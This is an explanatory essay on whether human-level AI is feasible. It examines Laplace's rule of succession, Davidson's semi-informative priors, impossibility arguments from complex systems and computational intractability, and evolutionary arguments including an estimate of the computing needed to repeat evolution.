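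Both calculations assume that the cases are independent and that each could have been an exception. Evolved minds don't fit that assumption. They share ancestors, and a child has a brain because the parents had brains. Similarly, a surveyor who inspects ten thousand brick houses, all built by one builder from the same plan, learns a good deal about that builder, but he doesn't get ten thousand independent pieces of evidence about whether people can build in timber.

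Even if every brain had arisen independently, the number of brains would add little evidence. A mind that appeared in the Stone Age was certain to have evolved, whether or not human-level AI is feasible. Each such case therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a hundred billion of them would leave the probability unchanged. The cases that can change it are attempts to build a mind, which began within living memory.

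### The rule of succession

The calculation with *s* works only if someone supplies *s*, and people disagree about it enormously. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to get a probability from the tally of successes and failures alone, which is why people who want to avoid that argument find his rule of succession attractive. For a record with no successes, the derivation is short:

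1. Assume that every trial has the same chance *p* of success, that the trials are independent, and that nobody knows *p*.
2. Before the first trial, treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior.
3. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is the integral of (1 − *p*)ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*n* + 1).
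4. In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
5. Divide the second result by the first. Given *n* failures so far, the chance that the next *m* trials also fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).
6. The chance of at least one success in those *m* trials is whatever remains, which is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

For a single further trial, this is 1/(*n* + 2). Simple counting gives the same answer after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials.

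Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, which is close to human-level AI but adds a condition about cost. Researchers usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so the years from 1957 to 2020 count as 64 failures. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance that AGI arrives in 2021, and a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, that it arrives between 2021 and the end of 2036. After five more failures, from 2021 to 2025, the rule would give a chance of 11/81, or about 14%, for 2026 to 2036.

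The rule has been criticized ever since Laplace applied it to the sunrise. He took the world to be 5,000 years old, or 1,826,213 sunrises, which gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again tomorrow. Critics found this absurd because nobody thinks the chance of the sun failing to rise is even that high. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that many of them ignored his explanation. Laplace meant the figure for someone who knows only the number of past sunrises, and he knew that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident.

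Nobody is as ignorant about technology as Laplace's rule assumes. Davidson remarks in his shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* that the rule would make the same predictions about building a ladder to the moon as about touching a goat. The problem is clearest at the start of the record, because ambitious research almost never succeeds quickly. When *n* is 0, the rule gives a 50% chance that researchers would produce human-level AI in the first year of trying and a 91% chance (10/11) that they would do it within ten years.

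The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it is, so dividing the same period into shorter trials makes success look more likely, even though the amount of work done is the same. If each day is a trial, the chance of success within the first year is 365/366, or 99.7%. For the first ten years, Davidson gets 83% from two-year trials and 99% from monthly ones.

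In the comments on Davidson's 2021 post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that the choice of unit soon stops mattering. He is right about the later years. After 64 years of failure, daily trials give a 20.0% chance of success in the next sixteen years, and yearly trials give 19.8%. But Davidson replied that the two agree only after so much time that the rule would have given success a high probability by then. The 20% comes from lowering an absurdly high starting estimate after 64 years of failure, and someone who had started with a sensible estimate would have reached a different figure.

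### Davidson's repair

Davidson kept Laplace's model of repeated trials with an unknown chance of success but replaced the assumptions that caused problems. His version has four inputs.

The first-trial probability is the chance of success that someone should have given the first trial before work began. Laplace's rule sets it at one half. Davidson estimated it by comparing AGI with several kinds of past development, a choice that raises its own problems. For yearly trials, he favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and would choose about 1 in 300 if he had to name a single figure.

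The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower that first estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which explains the method, gives an example that starts at 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. A large number suits someone who starts out confident about how difficult the task is. Davidson mostly used one, as Laplace did.

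With one virtual success, the whole repair amounts to adding *N* − 2 imaginary failures to Laplace's tally before the real ones begin. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials becomes *m*/(*n* + *m* + *N* − 1). This formula makes it possible to see how much the failures from 1957 to 2020 contribute by themselves:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance over 16 years, before any failures | Chance over 16 years, after 64 failures |
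|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The record greatly lowers the probability for anyone who expected quick success, but hardly changes it for anyone who expected the work to take a long time. A person who starts at 1 in 1,000 ends up with a very low probability, but almost entirely because of that starting point rather than the 64 failures. Davidson reaches the same conclusion. In his framework, the failures up to 2020 tend to rule out a probability above about 15% for success by 2036, but they can't justify one below about 5%. Anyone who goes lower must have believed before research began that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or must be using evidence from outside the framework.

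The repair also removes the problem with units, if people choose a first-trial probability that fits the unit of time. Suppose someone would have given AI researchers a 10% chance of success in their first twenty years. Then *N* is 181 for yearly trials and 2,161 for monthly trials. Either way, after accounting for the failures up to 2020, the chance of success in the next sixteen years is about 6%.

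A third input is the start date, before which failures don't count. Starting in 2000 raises Laplace's 20% to 43%, because it leaves only twenty failures, and starting in 1800 lowers it to 7%. The later date makes sense if human-level AI needs hardware as powerful as the human brain, because earlier years then offered no real chance of success. According to a note in an older copy of Open Philanthropy's report, 2000 was about when a billion dollars could first buy hardware that matched one estimate of the brain's power.

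A defender of the objection might prefer a much earlier start date, because people have failed to build minds throughout history. Davidson tried 5000 BC, but gave ancient years less weight because technology advanced so slowly then that each year offered far fewer opportunities to succeed. In one calculation, which weights each year by its technological progress, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 count as 139 modern years. Including them lowers a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 to 1 in 239. Early start dates pull the high estimates for 2036 down towards 5% but barely change the low ones.

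The last input is the definition of a trial. Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, although far more people worked on AI in 2020, with vastly better machines. Davidson therefore ran the calculation in two other ways. One uses researcher-years, where one researcher-year is a year's work by one researcher. He assumed that a typical field grows by about 4% a year and counted each increase of that size as one trial. His preferred source suggested that AI was growing by 11% a year, which amounts to nearly three trials a year.

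The other version uses the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Drawing on an OpenAI study of image recognition, he assumed that 5% more computing is worth about the same as 1% more researchers, so one trial is a 20% increase in computing. As a check, he also assumed a 50% chance of success by the time developers had used as much computation on one system as a brain performs in thirty years of life, or as much as the evolution of the brain required. Because research tends to have diminishing returns, he counted proportional growth in both versions, so going from 100 researcher-years to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

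Davidson's central estimates for AGI by the end of 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. He then combined the three, giving each a starting weight of 30% and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave about 8% by the end of 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. He made these forecasts in early 2021, before ChatGPT, and they depend on how he then expected research and computing to grow. In the central case, for example, he assumed that spending on computation would rise to $1 billion by 2036. He also warned that he chose the weights by intuition and that other people would have chosen differently.

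### Leaving room for impossibility

An empty record can lower the probability most by changing the weights on the forecasting methods as failures accumulate. Each method gains or loses weight according to the probability it gave to an empty record. If two methods start with equal weight, and the first gave the record a probability of 50% while the second gave it 25%, their weights become two thirds and one third. This applies the likelihood ratio to rival forecasting methods instead of rival claims.

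In his exchange with Sempere, Davidson showed that Laplace's rule can lead to an odd result. Suppose a man gives 20% to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. Under the rule, 64 straight failures had only a 1 in 65 chance, whereas they were certain if AGI is impossible. By 2020 he therefore gives about 94% to impossibility (Davidson wrote 92%) and only a little over 1% to AGI by 2036. A second man also starts with 20% on impossibility but thinks the first year had a 1 in 100 chance of success if AGI is possible. The failures surprise him much less, so he ends with 29% on impossibility and 6.3% on AGI by 2036.

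The second man was much less hopeful than the first in 1956 but is now several times more hopeful. Haldane's formula has the same structure as the first man's reasoning, with half the weight on there never being an exception, and it would put the chance of success by 2036 at about 0.3%. So the empty record supports an extreme conclusion only if you assume that AI was probably either impossible or very easy, and hardly anyone would defend that view of a hard engineering problem.

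### Objections to the method

Davidson published three academic reviews with the report. One reviewer called it the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, but he wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. His main complaint was that a single probability doesn't show how much confidence lies behind it. For example, a person may give heads a probability of one half because she has tested the coin and found it fair, or because she knows nothing about it. He would have kept the different estimates separate, each with its own weight, so that decision-makers could take the uncertainty into account. Davidson accepted that merging the estimates into one number was a choice that suits some ways of making decisions and not others. Quoting the range from 1% to 18% along with the 8% helps, though the ends of the range depend on the same kind of judgement as the 8%.

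The reviewer also doubted that a fixed chance per trial can describe research that needs several breakthroughs in a row or research that a hostile government might interrupt. If three discoveries have to come in order, success is almost impossible in the first years and more likely later. Davidson had tested models of this kind, and they gave much lower probabilities for the early years. After a few decades, though, their estimates for the next trial were within a factor of two of his own, because they assume no knowledge of how many steps remain. In an appendix to the Open Philanthropy copy, he argues more generally that the result depends on the inputs and little on the mathematical form, though he admits the argument isn't watertight. Even if it is right, it moves the dispute to the first-trial probability, the input with the least evidence behind it.

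A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejected the first-trial probability altogether. He denied that AI research had any clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all the later ones, and he called the result "useless". This seems too harsh. A person can reasonably ask how likely a new field is to reach its main goal within fifty years, and the first-trial probability is a way of writing down the answer, even though nothing in 1957 resembled a coin toss. Someone who answers 5% is committed to roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. The method can't establish whether 5% was a good answer, but she can use it to work out what she should believe after the failures.

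Sempere suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. Davidson starts with a low probability because AGI is a "highly ambitious" goal, then lowers it again for each year of failure. But perhaps people know the goal is so ambitious only because it hasn't been reached in sixty-five years of work. The founders of the field were far more hopeful. Davidson answered that the description would have been fair in 1956, since building a machine that could do almost all human labour was already an enormous ambition. But he conceded that knowing about the failures may have influenced the range he chose, in which case his probabilities are too low. No calculation can fully remove this doubt, because anyone who now estimates the odds as of 1956 already knows what came next.

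Sempere also raised an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave observers. If an early AGI had killed everyone, nobody would be here to notice that the record wasn't empty. Suppose that, of the 30% chance of success in the actuary's calculation, a third would have left no survivors. If AGI is feasible, the probability of an empty record, given that someone survives to look at it, is then 70/90, or about 78%. Her belief that AGI is feasible falls to 44% instead of 41%. Philosophers disagree about whether she should reason this way, but with numbers like these it makes little difference.

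Another commenter in that discussion, avturchin, argued that more people wonder about the date of AGI as it approaches. If their number doubles every ten years, about half of everyone who will ever ask will do so in the last ten years before AGI arrives, so anyone asking now is probably close to its arrival. The argument assumes that a person asking now is a random draw from everyone who will ever ask. It also assumes that AGI will arrive, which is part of what people dispute.

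Later assessments have mostly valued the method as a check on other forecasts. Epoch AI concluded in 2022 that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, but stressed that the numbers depend very heavily on which past cases are chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also values the method more as a check than for its specific outputs. Forecasts that model the details of AI development may share mistakes that a method ignoring those details is unlikely to make. The survey also says that Davidson's central estimates run from the middle of this century to as early as the 2030s. This is hard to reconcile with his own figures, since he gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2100 and, according to Epoch AI's summary, his probability doesn't reach 50% until after that.

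### Evidence of partial progress

Davidson deliberately left out the most obvious evidence, which is what machines can do and how fast they are improving. He asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received one letter a year. Each letter gives the number of researchers and the computing power they use, and says that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson uses the framework to work out how likely that person should think AGI is, and presents the answer as a starting point for people who know more.

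The omission matters because the length of a record is often the least informative thing about it. Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule suggests that it will stand for about another month, but we know that buildings usually last for decades. It would be a similar mistake to estimate when a bridge will open from the number of days it hasn't opened, without checking how much of it has been built.

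In 2021, Davidson thought that looking at current AI systems would lower the near-term estimates. The best systems were nowhere near AGI, and he estimated that anyone who could rule out AGI until the end of 2028 should lower his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 to about 4%. The framework is also too coarse to give a very different probability for a slightly easier version of AGI, even if machines had nearly reached that version and were still far from the harder one.

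Bayes' rule applies to partial progress in the same way as to failure. Suppose the actuary, whose odds have dropped to 0.7 to 1, learns that a machine can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. If she thinks this was 60% likely by 2026 if human-level AI is feasible, and 20% likely if it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3. Her odds rise to 2.1 to 1 and her probability to 68%, well above where she started. These numbers are invented too, and a sceptic can dispute them. If he thinks machines could easily learn such games and still never come near the full human range, his ratio is close to 1 and the news hardly changes his probability. He then has to say which partial successes would be unlikely if he were right, preferably before a machine achieves them.

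## Does the existence of brains show that intelligence can be built?

Brains are evidence that intelligence is feasible, and this evidence doesn't depend on how long engineers have tried or how often they have failed. People usually go straight from the existence of brains to the conclusion that engineers can probably build something similar. Written out slowly, the first part of the argument looks like this:

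1. A brain is a physical object, and its parts obey the same laws as everything else.
2. Brains produce intelligence.
3. So some arrangements of matter produce intelligence.
4. So the laws of physics don't forbid such an arrangement.
5. So they don't forbid someone from making one.

Someone who believes that an immaterial soul does the thinking can reject the first step of the argument. Someone else may object that a brain does nothing alone, because it needs a body, food and other people to learn from. That objection changes the example from a brain to a living person in ordinary surroundings, but this is also an arrangement of matter, so the rest of the argument still works.

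The existence of brains is weaker evidence that people can build intelligence than it sounds. Physical laws apply equally to things that grow and things people build, so no law restricts intelligence to things that grew. But something can exist without people being able to make it, at least within a given time. For example, thousand-year-old oaks exist, but no forester can produce one within a year.

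The argument therefore rebuts the claim that the laws of nature rule out building any kind of intelligence. Anyone who, like Davidson, reserves some probability for AGI being impossible should assign very little of it to physics ruling AGI out and most of it to the work being beyond human engineers.

### From matter to computers

Even if some matter can be intelligent, a computer may not be the right sort of matter. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an essay that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues in one sentence that people can in principle understand the brain's parts and build computers that do the same things. People can also understand a stomach's parts, but a computer that simulated a stomach perfectly wouldn't digest food.

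On the other hand, a computer that simulates an adding machine really adds. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, groups thinking with adding, because imitating a process that works on information can mean actually carrying it out. This seems right for human-level AI, which is defined only by whether a machine can do the tasks. A proof from a simulated mathematician is still a proof. The definition doesn't cover whether the machine would also feel anything.

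Someone still has to show that a computer could produce the right outputs. The most general argument that it could relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a simple idealised computer can work out anything a person could work out by following fixed rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea, proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a universal computer can simulate it. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because ordinary computers can't simulate every such system perfectly. Anyone who applies the principle to an ordinary data centre is also assuming that a good approximation of the brain is enough for thinking.

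Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith attack this argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They accept that the brain is entirely physical, but they point out, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture about physics and not a theorem. They add that to simulate a brain, an engineer would have to know the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, the equation that governs them and everything that reaches the brain from outside, and that nobody can obtain all of this.

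This is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain particle by particle, but Rapaport replies that most AI researchers don't want to. He separates emulation, which reproduces how a system works inside, from simulation, which only has to reproduce what the system does. There is also no standard human brain to copy, since people vary in ability, and a machine's ability only has to fall within the human range.

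Landgrebe and Smith also object that an exact simulation of one brain would follow a single course of events and couldn't predict an open environment. But the brain can't predict it either. If a nurse gets through a shift she couldn't have predicted, an exact simulation of her should get through it too.

Another argument for computers starts from neural networks instead of physics. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* points out, not that training on finite data will find them. As with the oak, showing that something can exist doesn't provide a method of getting it.

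### Kelvin and urea

*Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* uses history to get from possible to probable. Its main example is vitalism, the doctrine that living things depend on some principle that dead matter lacks. Lord Kelvin, a pioneer of thermodynamics, thought that an animal's body most probably doesn't work as a heat engine. He called the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on", and gave as examples human free will and the growth of generations of plants from one seed. The essay contrasts this view with Wöhler's synthesis of urea in 1828.

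According to the essay, Kelvin mistook his own ignorance for a property of living things. The essay treats this as understandable, since he had never seen an X-ray image of DNA or the fibres that slide past one another when a muscle contracts. If a man tosses a coin and hides it, his friend's ignorance of how it landed is a fact about the friend, not about the coin. The essay argues that people who find intelligence too mysterious for machines are repeating Kelvin's mistake.

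The textbook story that the synthesis of urea ended vitalism is probably too simple. According to a note to the essay, some historians think the synthesis played a fairly small part in vitalism's decline, as one instance among many. Kelvin's words also come from a volume published in 1894, sixty-six years after Wöhler's experiment, and one of the century's leading physicists would probably not have written them if urea had settled the matter.

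The parallel weakens the argument that intelligence can't be built because nobody can see how mere transistors could think. Nobody in Kelvin's day could see how mere chemistry could turn a seed into a tree, yet it does. (Philosophers still argue about free will, his other example.) But Wöhler made only urea, which kidneys excrete, rather than a kidney. The closest parallel in AI might be a machine that writes one good paragraph. This would show that writing the paragraph doesn't require a brain, but it would show much less about everything else that brains do.

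The history also gives reason to expect slow progress. Biologists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, 125 years after the synthesis of urea. Someone in 1828 could have been wrong to believe in vitalism but right to expect that nobody then alive would explain how a seed works.

The essay compares the prediction of machine intelligence to "a mountain of similar-sounding guesses that have been vindicated". It doesn't list the guesses that failed or are unresolved, so readers can't tell how often such guesses come true. The comparison therefore supports the claim that mystery is a poor reason for calling something impossible, but it doesn't show how likely engineers are to succeed.

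### Complex systems

Some arguments that machine intelligence is impossible don't rely on the lack of precedent. *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) divides systems into two groups. Logic systems, such as a working steam engine, keep the same variables, behave regularly over time and work in much the same way wherever they are. Complex systems, such as the weather or a playground full of children, gain new variables, as when a child learns to swim. They also behave irregularly over time (they are "non-ergodic"), and their behaviour changes with their surroundings.

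A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. *Why machines will still not rule the world* borrows an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply one player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who wins half her rounds loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after a hundred rounds is about £13,150, but a player who won half her rounds has 52p.

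Machine learning also relies on averages, because training lowers a model's average error on a set of examples. Statistical theory gives reason to expect good results on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing situations outside any such distribution. They conclude that no sample can yield an adequate model, and therefore that no program can behave as people do.

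That conclusion assumes that a machine must have an adequate model of a complex system before it can act intelligently around one, which the mathematics doesn't establish. A model may work even if nothing guarantees that it will. Landgrebe and Smith mention that weather forecasts are never accurate over longer periods, but a forecast for tomorrow is still good enough for a farmer deciding when to cut hay. Rapaport's main reply is that people act on partial models too, and have to, because anyone who tried to take account of everything would never act. When Landgrebe and Smith demand the reliability of mathematical proof from self-driving cars, he answers that the cars only need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

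Rapaport also distinguishes between what is provably impossible and what nobody yet knows how to do. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith cite this as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean. But Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, only repeated statements that "known" or "existing" mathematics can't model complex systems, which show that nobody knows how to do it yet. To argue that nobody ever will, Landgrebe and Smith cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but established laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, and no one has named a law that an AGI would break.

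Brains pose a difficulty for this argument. *Why machines will still not rule the world* accepts that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and calls this ability intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with an unpredictable world without an adequate mathematical model, since on Landgrebe and Smith's view none exists. They can answer that the brain is itself a complex system, whereas a computer can only run a model. This answer exempts brains from the argument, but it rests on the disputed claim that no program engineers could find will do what a brain does.

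Existing machines are also a problem for this argument. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith claimed that machines can't learn to hold real conversations from recorded ones, and that even a machine with the intelligence of an ant is out of reach. They took their standard for ant-level intelligence from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots that could move around in changing surroundings and sense enough to survive and reproduce. A computer could prove theorems and still fail that test, so the claim about ants may well be true but have little bearing on human-level AI.

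The claim about conversation looks weaker now, since judges in 2025 picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the humans. A defender could say that the claim was about spontaneous replies over a longer period than a test allows. Landgrebe and Smith's example of surroundings too complex to sample properly was the dense traffic a self-driving car would face in downtown San Francisco. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers there, and they manage with partial models, as Rapaport would expect.

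In their newer paper, they are more careful about evidence. They acknowledge that flawed benchmarks don't prove the impossibility thesis, and that models still make measurable, if smaller, gains on tests that resist contamination. They also predict that, on constantly renewed tests, machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material. Anyone can check that prediction, and the scores on ARC-AGI-3's private games already count somewhat against it.

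### Learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that engineers could not find a suitable program by learning from examples of human behaviour, even if one is possible in principle. Their argument is compatible with the existence of brains, because they grant that thinking is a form of computation, and their result would hold even if every computation in the brain were quick.

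They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage, including flawless data on what people do in different situations and free use of any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *A*(*s*) is the program's choice, *B* is the set of available behaviours, *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. If people might do 5 of 100 available things, a random guess succeeds 5% of the time. The program only has to beat that rate by a margin, *ε*(*n*), which may shrink as situations become more complex, though not too fast. Ingenia also doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

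Van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove that this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows so fast with *n* that no realistic computer could keep up. Suppose a method needs 2ⁿ steps. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would finish in about a second if *n* were 60, but would need about 40,000 years if *n* were 100. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose some fast method succeeds at Ingenia's task.
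2. Take a source of yes-or-no questions with their answers, where each question is a string of *n* zeros and ones. Someone promises that either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing.
3. Give the questions and answers to the method as if they were situations and human behaviours.
4. Test the resulting program on new questions. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
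5. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. Otherwise none does.
6. The method would therefore tell the two cases apart quickly. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that problem intractable, so no such method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the proof's switch from human behaviour to arbitrary questions. Ingenia's method only had to learn what people do, but the proof allows data from any source that a program can sample quickly. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on a source designed to be difficult. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every source that can be sampled quickly, which computer scientists already knew.

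Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Problems that are intractable in general often have easy special cases. Guerzhoy's example is finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every such list, but a computer can quickly solve any list whose conditions each involve at most two variables.

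He also shows that the same reasoning would rule out machines that already exist. Without any changes, the proof would show that no machine could tractably learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, but neural networks learned to do this in 2012. Even learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones would be intractable by the same proof.

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated the objection that AI systems seem to work. They call the systems "decoys" and maintain that none meets even the theorem's low standard. But that standard is only slightly better than chance, and a language model continues a sentence as a person might far more often than a program that picks words at random would. They could reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations become ever more complex. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, but then the theorem doesn't establish how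 complex a situation must be before learning breaks down, and the situations people face might all be simpler than that.

Children raise a similar difficulty, because they learn to behave like the people around them, partly by example. If this were hopeless for every learner, children couldn't do it. They presumably manage because they start with brains that suit the task. Machine-learning researchers call such built-in tendencies inductive biases, and engineers can build them into machines. For example, the networks that learned to label photographs had an architecture that suits natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find the right biases for AGI, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

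To repair the theorem, someone would need either an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, or some part of human behaviour that no machine can learn. A spy who enciphers messages with a secret list of random numbers would be an example of the second, since no machine could learn to predict her output without the list. But no person could either, and the failure wouldn't count against the intelligence of the machine or the person.

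Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. Predictions of human-level AI don't strictly require such a proof, because a machine can match or beat people at a task without behaving as they do. AlphaZero, for example, surpassed people at chess without playing like them.

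## Does evolution's success show that engineers can succeed?

Brains show only that intelligence is possible, but how they evolved may show how hard it is to produce. Natural selection produced people without planning or understanding. Engineers can do both, so perhaps they can produce intelligence too, and much faster. This reasoning, called the evolutionary argument, is meant to show that engineers will probably build an intelligence.

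The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts it in two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

Therefore, unless something gets in the way, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Disasters, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention might get in the way. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

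A critic could accept that evolution produced intelligence but deny that engineers can do the same, because evolution may have needed an extremely complicated history or extraordinary luck. Chalmers therefore specifies in both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and he treats extraordinary luck as a kind of miracle. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but the first is no longer a plain fact of biology, because we know from fossils that human intelligence evolved but not how much luck that took.

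The roboticist Moravec (1978) had already made a bolder claim in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He held that if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature either, and that if we do find it in nature, designing one as good is "not an impossibly difficult task". This is false if it refers to the technology of any particular time. In 1976, when he wrote the first version, nobody could build a living cell from simple chemicals, though the world was full of them. The claim is more plausible if it refers to what people can eventually do.

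Moravec also compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects flew long before people did, and people had to wait for engines powerful enough for their weight. He remarked that with enough power, "a shingle will fly". He thought AI also needed more power, in the form of faster computers, because the machines of his day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human vision.

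In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a sceptical reader replied that the AI ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers might be enough with better programs. By a rough count, a single modern AI chip does over a billion times as much arithmetic per second as the standard research computer of 1976. Today's systems needed both the extra power and new ideas about how to use it.

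### Two arguments in one

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) identify two arguments behind claims that evolution's success shows engineers can succeed. One, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, is that if evolution could produce intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it, though not necessarily by a method that resembles evolution.

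This argument assumes that whatever is fairly easy for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Biology can't establish that, because it depends on how good engineers are. The assumption needs separate evidence that AI researchers are resourceful, or that people's ability to solve problems keeps growing. Shulman and Bostrom point out that too much confidence in researchers would make the argument unnecessary, because anyone who expects them to solve even problems that defeat evolution doesn't need to know that evolution produced intelligence.

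Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compare how evolution and people search for solutions. Evolution has huge populations and many generations, but it can only try small random changes near what already exists. People have theories, plans and foresight, but much less time. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were hard for evolution and fairly easy for people. Shulman therefore treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how hard a problem is, and he expects people to need less effort. He admits that how much less may vary from problem to problem.

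In Shulman and Bostrom's other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers could write a program that generates many simple artificial brains, tests them, keeps the best, makes altered copies and repeats the process. They wouldn't need any insight into how minds work, but they would need enough computing power to match the work natural selection did. We can't infer from the history of life that anyone will ever have that much.

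Both versions also assume that producing intelligence was not exceptionally hard for evolution itself.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much computing power a repeat would take. They counted only the work done by nervous systems, since engineers can plug a computer into the mains and don't have to reinvent the chemistry of living cells. The calculation goes like this:

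1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, there are 10²⁴ insect neurons. This is generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Multiply by ten to cover every other animal, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Humans make almost no difference. Before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons among them.
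3. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life did. Every second, it has to simulate 10³⁴ seconds of a neuron's activity.
4. Multiply by the cost of simulating one neuron for one second. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations and an electrically realistic one about 1.2 million. The most detailed models add up to four orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Models that treat neurons in groups can take up to three off the simple figure.

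Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one doesn't. Simulating a neuron takes at least about one operation per second, which makes the minimum total 10³⁴, a thousand times their lower figure.

The most powerful supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were getting ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would bring the figure to about 10³¹, which is roughly the printed lower limit but only a thousandth of the corrected one.

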